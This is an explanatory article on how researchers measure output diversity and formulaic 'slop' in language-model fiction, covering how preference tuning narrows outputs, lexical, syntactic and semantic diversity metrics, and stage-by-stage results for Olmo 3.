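# Measuring output diversity and formulaic "slop" in AI creative writing

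## What is measured, and what it is compared with

Output diversity is the variety among the texts that a language model writes. Readers of fiction tend to notice when it is missing. A chatbot asked for a story about a lighthouse keeper may write a good one, but if it gets the same request twenty times, it may write twenty stories with nearly the same name for the keeper, the same storm and the same reconciliation in the last paragraph. Many people call such writing "slop", meaning text that seems generic, formulaic or low in value, though the term has no agreed definition.

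Reading one good text can't show whether a model's other texts repeat it. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay about 2024 models, criticizes standard tests for scoring each text in isolation, which means they don't penalize repetition across texts. The same pattern appears when people write with a model's help. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI assistance improved individual stories but made them more alike as a group.

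### Sampling and preference tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. After "The keeper's name was", the probabilities might be 0.6 for Elias, 0.3 for Tom and 0.1 for Ngozi. A sample is one complete output, and repeated samples are several outputs for the same prompt.

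Two common settings change the draw. Temperature, written t, raises every probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At t = 2, Elias falls to 0.47 and Ngozi rises to 0.19. At t = 0.5, Elias rises to 0.78 and Ngozi falls to nearly 0. Top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability of p and discards the rest, so a top-p of 0.9 would exclude Ngozi.

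A base model has been trained only to continue text. Developers then usually apply preference tuning, which trains the model to produce answers that people, or models used in their place, rate above alternatives. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the usual method. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to score the preferred output higher. Further training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring outputs, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting too far from the model it started as.

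The arithmetic of this recipe is lopsided. Suppose that a share p of raters prefers output y to output y′, and that both were equally likely before tuning. At the optimum of the training objective, the odds of y against y′ are

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

If 80% of raters prefer one option, the odds start at 4 to 1. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the odds become 4^10, or about a million to one, and the model writes the majority's favorite 99.9999% of the time. The same thing happens with choices that hardly matter, such as which of two synonyms to use, so a slight preference among raters becomes near-certain in the output.

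That figure is a theoretical limit, and a real training run may stop well short of it, but the tendency toward it is still visible. When Slocum and colleagues tuned a small open model and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it repeatedly wrote about a Dr. Amelia with the same family tie to the patient. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* similarly concludes that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the distribution specified by the objective itself is already concentrated.

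Raters also help narrow the output. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared helpfulness scores in 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers in which both answers had the same correctness score. Raters tended to prefer the answer that was more probable under a base model, and so more familiar-sounding. They call this typicality bias. In their analysis, tuning on such ratings raises the base model's probabilities to a power γ = 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the bias (they estimate 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model). If γ were 3, a name that was twice as likely as another would become eight times as likely. When many stories are equally good, the tuned model therefore favors the more familiar ones. Applying this result from helpful answers to fiction is an extrapolation, but a plausible one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found in *Where does output diversity collapse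 in post-training?* (2026) that other stages of training also narrow the output, by amounts that vary with the training data.

Raising the temperature to get more varied output affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. At t = 1.4, one of the doctor stories from Slocum and colleagues again opens with Dr. Amelia, then breaks down into non-words and scraps of code. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which higher temperature correlated only weakly with judged novelty and more strongly with incoherence.

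### Four comparisons

Complaints about repetitive model fiction conflate four comparisons: repetition within one text, similarity among one model's samples, similarity among different models' outputs, and distance from human writing. Some invented openings, all for the prompt "Begin a story about a lighthouse", show the differences.

| Writer | One opening | Another opening |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Elias lit the lamp as the storm rolled in. | Thunder gathered offshore while Elias climbed to tend his light. |
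| Model B | The sea took the boat, and the sea took the dog, and the sea took the road. | Nobody paid the keeper, nobody fed the keeper, and nobody told the keeper to stop. |
| Model C | With a squall approaching, old Elias struck a match beneath the great lens. | The lighthouse ran for mayor that spring and lost by nine votes. |
| Two people | My aunt got the lighthouse in the divorce and rented it to a dentist. | Keeper wanted, said the card in the post office, no swimmers. |

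Model A rarely repeats a word within a single text. Its openings have 8 distinct words out of 9 and 10 out of 10, while Model B's sea opening has 7 out of 17.

The models' order reverses when each model's two openings are compared with each other. Model A wrote the same scene twice, while Model B wrote two scenes with little in common except their rhythm. Counting shared words would not show this, because Model A's openings share only one word, the name, and Model B's share two, "the" and "and".

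For that reason, researchers often compare meanings through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), that gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

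In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That gap overstates the problem, because the random pairs mostly answered different requests, and any two answers on the same subject will resemble each other somewhat. Jiang and colleagues offer the random pairs only as a guide to the similarity scale.

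Model C shows why similarity among different models needs its own test. Its openings look varied on their own, but one repeats Model A's scene, so a reader who switches from Model A to Model C may get another story about Elias in a storm. Among the real models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 25 models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, a larger one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.

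The overlap may be growing. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared only models from different providers. On a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average cosine distance between answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a broader set of open-ended requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They took one answer per model per prompt, so the trend applies to groups of models and is weak evidence about any single model.

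A model's writing can differ from human writing in either or both of two ways. Individual texts may not resemble something a person would write, and a set of texts may be less varied than a set by different people. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) examined both in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write to the same prompts. A judge then read a reference story and picked which of two candidate stories had the more similar narrative.

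An automatic judge compared a model's reference story with another story by the same model and one by a different writer. It picked the same model's story at rates mostly between 80% and 90%. The rate for human stories was 30.8%, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the test counted any two forum members as the same writer. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, between a group of models and a group of people, and the models' answers to its creative prompts still varied much less than the people's.

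More surprisingly, Thennal D K and Hatzel found that when human annotators were given one person's story, they judged a model's story to be closer to it than another person's story in 72.7% of judgments. That figure comes from only 11 sets of stories, but the large automatic comparison gave a similar result. They interpret this as convergence on a generic average story, which is fairly similar to everyone's but has none of the variation among them. Closeness to human writing can therefore be a good or a bad sign. The choice of human baseline also matters. Popular Reddit stories of 200 to 300 words are a reasonable match for a chatbot's short fiction but a poor substitute for published novels.

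Model A has a real counterpart in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish each stage of its training. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 stories per prompt from successive versions of it. Between the base model and one of the fully tuned versions, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while average cosine distance between the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another estimate, 16 samples contained about 7 effectively different stories from the base model and about 2.6 from the tuned version. Yet a language model acting as judge chose the tuned version's stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Depending on the measure, these results could be used to argue that tuning helped or that it did harm.

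### Construct validity

Which score to trust depends on what it is meant to measure. The degree to which a test measures what it is meant to is called construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Where the articles defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested.

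People disagree about what "good writing" is, and a better score on these measures may not mean better writing. Among the lighthouse openings, Model B's sentence about the sea scores worst on repetition, but many readers would call it the best line any of the models wrote, because the repetition creates its effect. The doctor story that became incoherent at t = 1.4 is full of words that appear nowhere else, and every one of them would raise a count of distinct words. The Olmo base model's stories differed widely in meaning but lost nearly every comparison, and some of that variety may come only from stories failing in different ways.

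Bean and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that bear on validity. A measure of formulaic writing should correlate with other such measures (convergent validity) and not with something unrelated, such as length (discriminant validity). It should also cover the important parts of formulaic writing, which for fiction means names and plots as well as phrases.

### Correlation, agreement and ratings

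Much of this evidence is reported as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation between them. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 between a repetition score and readers' ratings accounts for only 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlation also depends on whether each data point is a single story or a model's average. A score may correlate strongly with quality across the averages of ten models and still be useless for telling a good story from a bad one by the same model.

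Readers' ratings are only worth predicting if readers agree to some extent, and raw agreement flatters them. Suppose two people label 100 passages as slop or not slop, agree on 86, and each call 80 of them slop. Two people who applied those labels at random, at the same rates, would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

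Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators in Thennal D K and Hatzel also agreed 86% of the time, but their kappa works out to about 0.72 because they were choosing between two stories in random order, where chance agreement is about 50%. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

Researchers dispute whether a low kappa reflects noise (from careless raters or vague instructions) or differences in taste. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If so, some sharpening toward the majority helps. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* objects that researchers dismiss differences in preference as noise and then optimize for mass popularity. Using 25 raters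 per item, Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare texts, matched human ratings less well on answers that split the raters, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. For fiction, it seems safer to assume by default that disagreement reflects taste.

Leaderboards often skip scores altogether and collect votes between pairs of stories. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, turns such votes into a rating R for each model. The expected score of model A against model B is

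E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. A 200-point lead raises this to about 76%. After each vote, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by the same number of points, which is larger after an upset. The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a strength s and sets the chance that A beats B at s_A / (s_A + s_B). This is equivalent to the Elo formula if s = 10^(R/400), where R is the Elo rating. Unlike Elo's vote-by-vote updates, a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once, so their order does not matter. With both methods, a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool.

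Reward models in preference tuning usually learn from the same Bradley–Terry formula that pairwise leaderboards use. Each vote compares two stories, and the formula doesn't account for whether the winner is the same story that won the last vote, so leaderboards and this kind of training both miss such repetition. The tuned Olmo model's 97% win rate over its base model is a lead of about 600 points on the Elo scale.

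## Variety of words and sentence patterns

A computer can count repetition across stories, which pairwise votes miss. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "The old clock ticked and the old clock stopped" has 9 words, 6 of them different, so its ratio is 6/9, or about 0.67.

Distinct-n extends the ratio to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

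distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio, and distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of neighboring words. The clock sentence has 8 such pairs, but "the old" and "old clock" each occur twice, so only 6 are distinct and the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Researchers usually pool many outputs before counting, so a phrase that appears once in every story lowers the score even though no single story repeats it.

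The measure comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), a paper on how to stop chatbots from answering almost anything with replies like "I don't know". A thousand copies of that reply contain 3,000 words but only 3 different ones, so their distinct-1 is 0.001. Counting different words detects this failure well because the replies are identical word for word.

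### Why longer texts score lower

Both ratios tend to fall as a text gets longer, even if the style stays the same. Every added word raises the total, but only a word that hasn't appeared before raises the count of different words, and common words like "the" repeat often. If the clock sentence continues with "and the old dog slept", its type-token ratio drops from 0.67 to 8/14, or 0.57.

Shorter texts tend to score higher on distinct-n. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scored a sample of news articles in full, then scored only their first three sentences. The sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4 was 2.64 for the full articles and 3.04 for the openings, although the same journalists wrote both. A model that writes shorter stories will therefore look more inventive on this measure than one that writes longer ones.

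Researchers who study children's speech have criticized the type-token ratio for decades. *Measurement of Lexical Diversity in Children's Spoken Language* found no relation between the ratio and age from 2 to 6. By this measure, children with an expressive language disorder even had more varied speech than typically developing children.

One correction is the measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD. The software reads through the text and updates the type-token ratio after each word. When the ratio falls to 0.72, the software counts one stretch, resets the ratio and carries on. It then does the same from the last word to the first. With N words in total, and F stretches in each direction, the formula in *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that play patients with depression, is

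MTLD = ½ (N / F_forward + N / F_backward).

In the clock sentence, the first five words are all different. The second "the" brings the ratio to 5/6, and the second "old" brings it to 5/7, or 0.71, which completes a stretch. The two leftover words contain no repeat, so they add nothing to the count of stretches, and N/F is 9/1. When the sentence is read backward, the ratio reaches the threshold only at the ninth word, which gives 9 again, so the MTLD is 9. Real applications need far more text. *PSI-Bench* leaves out anything under 100 tokens because the score is unstable below that.

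A story twice as long has about twice as many stretches, so its average stretch stays about the same length. Because MTLD resets the ratio after each stretch, it ignores repetition over longer distances. If a model describes every lighthouse in the same twelve unusual words, each story may still score well on its own. This may be one reason every model in *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, scored above the matching human texts on MTLD.

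Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) keeps the pooled count and changes what it is divided by. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, divide the number of different words, N, by the number that random drawing would produce. Suppose that a vocabulary has V equally likely words. One draw misses a particular word with probability (V − 1)/V, and C draws all miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. The expected number of different words is V times the chance of not missing, so

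EAD = N / (V [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

Nine rolls of a six-sided die, for example, show 6 × (1 − (5/6)^9) = 4.8 different faces on average.

Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how varied the replies from ten dialogue systems were. EAD correlated with the ratings slightly better than distinct-1 did, at 0.70 against 0.67 on one dataset and 0.60 against 0.56 on the other. With only ten systems, differences that small are weak evidence that EAD is the better measure. The instructions also told raters that it is harder to add new words in long sentences and asked them to allow for this, which is the same adjustment that EAD makes.

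EAD also calls for caution with fiction because the size of its correction depends on the amount of text. Liu and colleagues recommend a vocabulary of about 30,500. At that size, 1,000 random draws produce about 984 different words, so for a single 1,000-word story EAD is almost the same as the raw ratio and has the same bias against length. Real prose repeats words much sooner than random draws do because some words are far more common than others. For a pool of 100 such stories, the expected number of different words is about 29,400, so the correction is large. For much bigger pools, the divisor stops growing and EAD becomes a count of different words, which rises with length. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed steady as length increased on film subtitles and Reddit posts but fell on tweets.

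The safest correction is also the crudest, which is to compare equal amounts of text.

### Overlap and compression

Self-BLEU compares texts with each other. BLEU began as a score for machine translation. It computes the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a reference translation, usually for each n from 1 to 4, and combines the shares by multiplying them and taking a root, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, used a model's own outputs as the references:

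self-BLEU = the average, over all texts t in a set, of BLEU(t, all the other texts).

A higher self-BLEU score means less variety. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on image captions, the output of an early text generator called LeakGAN overlapped somewhat more with unseen human captions than a plain language model's did (0.230 against 0.189, counting runs of up to five words). But LeakGAN's captions also overlapped far more with each other, with a self-BLEU of 0.780 against 0.408. LeakGAN would have looked better than the plain model if the tests had measured only overlap with human captions.

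Model A's two lighthouse openings have only one word in common, "Elias", and no pair of consecutive words. The share of matching word pairs is therefore 0, which makes the product 0. Self-BLEU thus rates the openings as perfectly varied, although both describe the same storm. Some versions of the formula replace zeros with small numbers, but this hardly changes the result.

Self-BLEU also depends on the size of the set, since a text is more likely to have a match among 500 others than among 5. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), a paper about finding prompts that provoke harmful output, controls for this by averaging the score over 100 random subsets of a fixed size. Self-BLEU is also slow to compute on large sets, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimated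 that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 short instructions.

A file-compression program does a similar job in seconds. Gzip shortens a file by replacing a string that it has already met with a pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is

size of the original text / size of the compressed text,

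and again a higher number means less variety. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that this ratio correlates strongly with most of the n-gram scores. In a set of texts of about 370 words each, the ratio was 2.90 for people who wrote alone, 2.94 for people who wrote with GPT-3 and 3.06 for people who wrote with a version of it tuned to follow instructions. The differences are small, but length can't explain them.

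In other comparisons, length matters a great deal. Full news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, which made them look more repetitive than GPT-4's much shorter summaries of them, at 2.36. After every text was cut to the length of the shortest one for that article, the order reversed, with 2.27 for the articles and 2.29 for GPT-4. All six models then scored as more repetitive than the human-written summaries, which scored 2.19. However, cutting removes endings, where model fiction is often most predictable, and adding a new model may mean cutting and rescoring everything. Gzip also detects repetition only within a 32-kilobyte window, or roughly 5,500 words of English, so it can't detect that a phrase in the first of twenty long stories recurs in the last.

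### Repeated grammar

The story fragments "Slowly, the caterpillar inched" and "Fiercely, the beast breathed" have the same structure but share only the word "the". Their distinct-2 score is a perfect 6/6, yet a reader who meets thirty sentences built this way will notice the pattern. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024), the source of both fragments, presents a method for finding such patterns.

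Shaib and colleagues use software to find syntactic templates, the sequences of parts of speech that a model repeats most often. The software first labels every word with its part of speech, such as adverb, determiner (words like "the" and "a"), noun or past-tense verb. Fragments with different words can have the same sequence of labels, such as adverb, comma, determiner, noun, past-tense verb. The software then counts every sequence of four to eight labels across a model's outputs and keeps the most frequent ones, for instance the top 100.

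They tested models from 2023 and 2024, mostly on summaries. On average, 95% of the models' summaries of movie reviews contained at least one six-label template, compared with 38% of the human texts. Like the word counts, this result needs scrutiny, because a longer summary has more chances to contain a template. Measured per word, the gap nearly disappears for some models. GPT-4o's summaries contained 0.041 templates per word, and the human reference summaries contained 0.040. For news summaries the gap remains, with at least 0.024 for every model and 0.013 for people. For medical reviews, which people also write to a formula, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than the human authors.

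Changing the temperature or top-p barely affected the grammatical templates. With OLMo, an open model, about 97% of movie summaries contained a template at every setting, even though more random sampling changed the words.

Templates don't seem to originate in preference tuning, either. Shaib and colleagues found 75% of OLMo's templates among the 50,000 most common six-label runs in a sample of its pretraining text, but only 34% of its other label runs. The earliest saved version of the model they examined had already learned the templates. Some overlap is expected, because patterns common in English will be common in both the pretraining text and the model's output. Still, the results suggest that tuning mostly changes how often a model uses patterns it already has.

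### Stock phrases in a chatbot's memoir

Stock phrases fall between single words and sentence patterns. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir generated with ChatGPT in 2022, with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, the American historian's autobiography. Massaro also compared two larger collections of about 8 million words each, one from various models and one from people, and included *Lessness*, a short prose work by Samuel Beckett that reuses the same few phrases throughout.

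| Text | Words | Different words, as a share of all words | Different four-word runs, as a share of all such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lessness* | 1,541 | 0.112 | 0.418 |
| ChatGPT memoir | 31,147 | 0.074 | 0.756 |
| *Henry Adams* (excerpt) | 31,002 | 0.151 | 0.989 |
| Model collection | 8,000,005 | 0.006 | 0.688 |
| Human collection | 8,000,010 | 0.015 | 0.887 |

Only texts of similar length can be compared here. Otherwise the ChatGPT memoir would appear to have nearly five times the verbal variety of the human collection. In each matched pair, the human writing has more varied words and phrases. Adams almost never repeats a four-word sequence.

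Massaro's first hypothesis was that models rely more heavily on a few phrases. The test uses Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first. A plot of frequency against rank on logarithmic scales is therefore close to a line with a slope of −1. The line is much flatter for four-word phrases, and it would be level if every phrase occurred exactly once. A steeper line means that a few phrases take up more of the text. The slope was −0.18 for the human collection and −0.38 for the model collection, and it was −0.03 for Adams and −0.35 for the memoir. These results supported the hypothesis, which still held after Massaro removed phrases that occur only once, although the slopes of the two large collections were then closer, at −0.50 for the human collection and −0.62 for the model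 collection.

The second hypothesis was that models repeat some stock phrases with different word forms, which hides the repetition. Massaro therefore expected the gap to widen after reducing every word to its dictionary form, with "ticked" becoming "tick". The hypothesis failed, as the slopes for the large collections moved only to −0.20 and −0.40. Synonyms could still hide repetition, since reducing "began" to "begin" doesn't match it with "started".

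The phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the model collection and 870 times in the human one. "As an AI" occurs 110 times in the memoir, while Adams's most common three-word phrase, "he could not", occurs 22 times. Some of that difference comes from the memoir's subject, since an AI writing about itself is more likely to use the phrase "as an AI". The two large collections are better evidence because the memoir is a single book by a 2022 chatbot, compared with the work of a famous stylist. Differences in the collections' topics could also affect their phrase counts.

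Massaro goes further and argues that less variety in phrasing means fewer ideas. The argument assumes that different word sequences express different meanings, as Massaro acknowledges, but Model A's openings are a counterexample.

Beckett's *Lessness* is an even stronger reason not to treat these numbers as a measure of literary merit. It has the lowest share of different four-word runs in the table, even though its short length should raise that share. Massaro cites a 1973 analysis by the novelist J. M. Coetzee, who found that every word in the second half of the text also appears in the first. Massaro presents *Lessness* as deliberately artificial and accepts that repetition can carry rhetorical weight. But the count doesn't separate repetition that a writer chose from repetition that a chatbot produces habitually.

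### Model size and tuning

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, measured diversity in words, grammar and meaning. Among other tasks, six open models continued 10,000 story prompts from Reddit, writing one story per prompt. For words, they averaged distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 over samples of a fixed size, which removes most of the length problem. For grammar, they used software to draw a tree for each sentence showing which words depend on which, then averaged the differences between trees. For meaning, they averaged the distances between sentence embeddings.

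People's stories were more varied than the models' in words, grammar and meaning. For words, people scored 59.0 and the models scored between 52.3 and 56.9. The gap was widest for grammar, where people scored 65.4 and the highest-scoring model 58.1, and narrowest for meaning, where people scored 44.9 and the highest-scoring model 43.9. The three scales aren't directly comparable, so the gaps show only roughly where models fall furthest short.

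In a closer analysis of grammar, more than 99% of the sentence structures in the models' stories fell within the range of human ones, but the models covered only 35% to 75% of the structures that people used. Each model sentence was plausible on its own, and the narrower range was visible only across the whole set. The models overused phrases that add a noun and its description to a sentence without a full verb, such as "her voice soft" and "its feathers stained with blood".

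Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), variety of words rose steadily with size, while variety of meaning stayed flat. Variety of grammar peaked at 7 billion parameters, but a peak in a single model family could easily be chance.

The instruction-tuned models used more varied words than their base models, but less varied grammar and a somewhat narrower range of meaning. Guo and colleagues could separate the stages of tuning for OLMo, and found that training on example answers changed little, while preference tuning made the words more varied and the grammar less varied. The newer Olmo 3 also had more varied wording but less varied meaning after tuning. Someone who tracked only distinct-n during training would conclude that tuning had made these models more diverse.

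Across models and tasks, the correlation between variety of words and variety of meaning was −0.14, so either one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. Asking the models to "be as creative as possible" had little effect on any of the three measures. Each prompt got only one story, so the results describe variety across prompts. A model might score higher or lower if given the same prompt twenty times.

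Guo and colleagues also compared diversity with an automatic quality score, which measured how closely a story's content matched its prompt. In a 2024 preprint of the same work, they reported that the score's correlation for stories was −0.43 with variety of words and −0.73 with variety of grammar. These correlations don't show that varied writing is worse, because a story that takes its prompt in an unexpected direction will lose points.

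### Shuffling the words

Randomly shuffling the words of the clock sentence can produce "old the clock and stopped the ticked clock old". Distinct-1 is still 6/9 and EAD is also unchanged, because the words are the same. MTLD happens to stay at 9. But all 8 pairs of neighboring words are now different, so distinct-2 rises from 0.75 to its maximum of 1, and the nonsense scores higher than the original sentence.

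Shuffling the words in a whole collection of stories would have the same effect. It would break up stock phrases, which lowers self-BLEU and the compression ratio, and scatter the parts of speech, which breaks up the templates. The stories would contain the same words but be unreadable. Guo and colleagues recorded a real case of this when they measured OLMo at different points in its training. Its variety of words was exceptionally high at the very start, when it was producing random tokens, and fell sharply once it began to learn English.

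Researchers therefore usually require texts to be coherent before they measure diversity. This excludes the shuffled stories but doesn't show which of two coherent texts is better. The original clock sentence repeats "the old clock" to put "stopped" in the same position as "ticked". Replacing the second "old clock" with "antique timepiece" would raise distinct-1 from 6/9 to 8/9 but make the sentence worse.

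The counts are most reliable for detecting repeated phrases. If a model and a group of people write equal amounts of text from the same prompts, a lower distinct-4 or higher self-BLEU for the model is good evidence that it reuses phrases, and the software can list which ones. A good score is much weaker evidence of variety, because a model can get one by telling the same story twenty times in different words.

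## Variety of meaning across repeated answers

Researchers compare the meanings of stories to detect when a model repeatedly tells the same one in different words. Measures of wording can miss this repetition because synonyms change the words but keep the meaning. For example, self-BLEU and distinct-2 both rate "The old keeper lit the lamp before the storm arrived" and "An elderly warden kindled his lantern ahead of a tempest" as perfectly varied because they have no words in common, although they describe the same event.

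Most measures of semantic diversity start from the cosine similarity or distance between the embeddings of pairs of answers to the same prompt, and differ in how they combine these values. If two answers' embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, their cosine distance is 0.1.

### Distances, effective numbers and contradictions

The simplest method averages the distance over every pair. For K outputs, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and

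mean pairwise distance = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs / number of pairs.

Suppose a model writes four stories, two copies of one story and two copies of an unrelated one, and the two different stories have a similarity of 0. Two of the six pairs are identical and have a distance of 0. The other four pairs have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The mean distance between stories can't show how they are grouped. If a set of four contains two unrelated stories, each appearing twice, the mean pairwise distance is 0.67. Four different stories that each have a similarity of 1/3 to all the others have the same mean, but they give the reader four loosely related stories instead of two.

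The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, tells these sets apart by estimating how many different items a set effectively contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all K outputs, with every entry divided by K. The next step is to find the table's eigenvalues, which describe how its contents divide among independent directions. Here they always add up to 1. If λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn, then

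Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

where an eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing to the sum. For the two identical pairs, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. For the four loosely related stories, they are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score is 3.46. A set of identical outputs scores 1, and a set of K unrelated outputs scores K. The keeper sentence and its thesaurus copy score 1.22.

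The score gives little weight to rare outputs. Fifteen copies of one story plus a single unrelated story score only 1.26. The score also can't exceed the number of samples, so 16 samples can't show whether a model can write 20 different stories or 2,000.

Embeddings have a weakness of their own, which is that a small change in wording can matter a great deal. If the keeper smashed the lamp instead of lighting it, only one word would change, and an embedding model might still place the two sentences close together. Diversity by natural language inference (NLI) is better suited to this case. It uses a classifier that reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The similarity of a pair is

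s = P(entailment) − P(contradiction),

averaged over both reading orders, and the diversity of a set is 1 minus the average s over all pairs. If the classifier gives the lit and smashed lamps a 0.90 probability of contradiction and a 0.02 probability of entailment in both orders, s is −0.88 and the diversity is 1.88. If it gives the thesaurus copy the reverse, the diversity is 0.12. Texts that have nothing to do with each other score about 1.

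Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers are awkward to apply to fiction. They are trained on single sentences, so researchers usually compare stories sentence by sentence, in order. One extra sentence at the start of a story shifts every later comparison. Two retellings of the same plot can also contradict each other in trivial ways, such as by giving a character different names. Because the measures have different weaknesses, papers often report several together. *CreativeInstruct* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, does this.

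### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues used all these measures to find where in training Olmo 3 lost variety. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and programming to fiction and contested opinions. They drew 16 samples for each prompt, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

The versions follow three training paths from one base model. On the Think path, the developers first trained the model on about 2.3 million example answers with written-out reasoning, all generated by two other models. They then applied preference tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on tasks and earns rewards for good outputs. The Instruct path starts from the first Think version and repeats the three stages with different data, including about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero versions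 go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

On average across the 15 tasks, the Think path lost 62% of the base model's embedding distance in the first stage and another 4% in preference tuning, then regained 4%. The Instruct path lost 38%, 23% and 5% in its three stages. Both ended with slightly more than a third of the base model's distance, while the RL-Zero versions kept 93%.

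The table below shows the results for stories written to Reddit prompts. The last column gives a language model's comparison of each version's stories with the base model's.

| Version | Variety of wording (EAD) | Mean embedding distance | Vendi Score | NLI diversity | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.23 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 1.16 | – |
| Think, after example answers | 0.73 | 0.240 | 2.9 | 1.13 | 96.8% |
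| Think, after preference tuning | 0.83 | 0.205 | 2.6 | 1.18 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.199 | 2.6 | 1.12 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after example answers | 0.72 | 0.276 | 3.2 | 1.02 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after preference tuning | 0.80 | 0.225 | 2.8 | 1.05 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.202 | 2.6 | 1.02 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (six versions) | 0.29–0.40 | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 1.14–1.16 | 49–55% |

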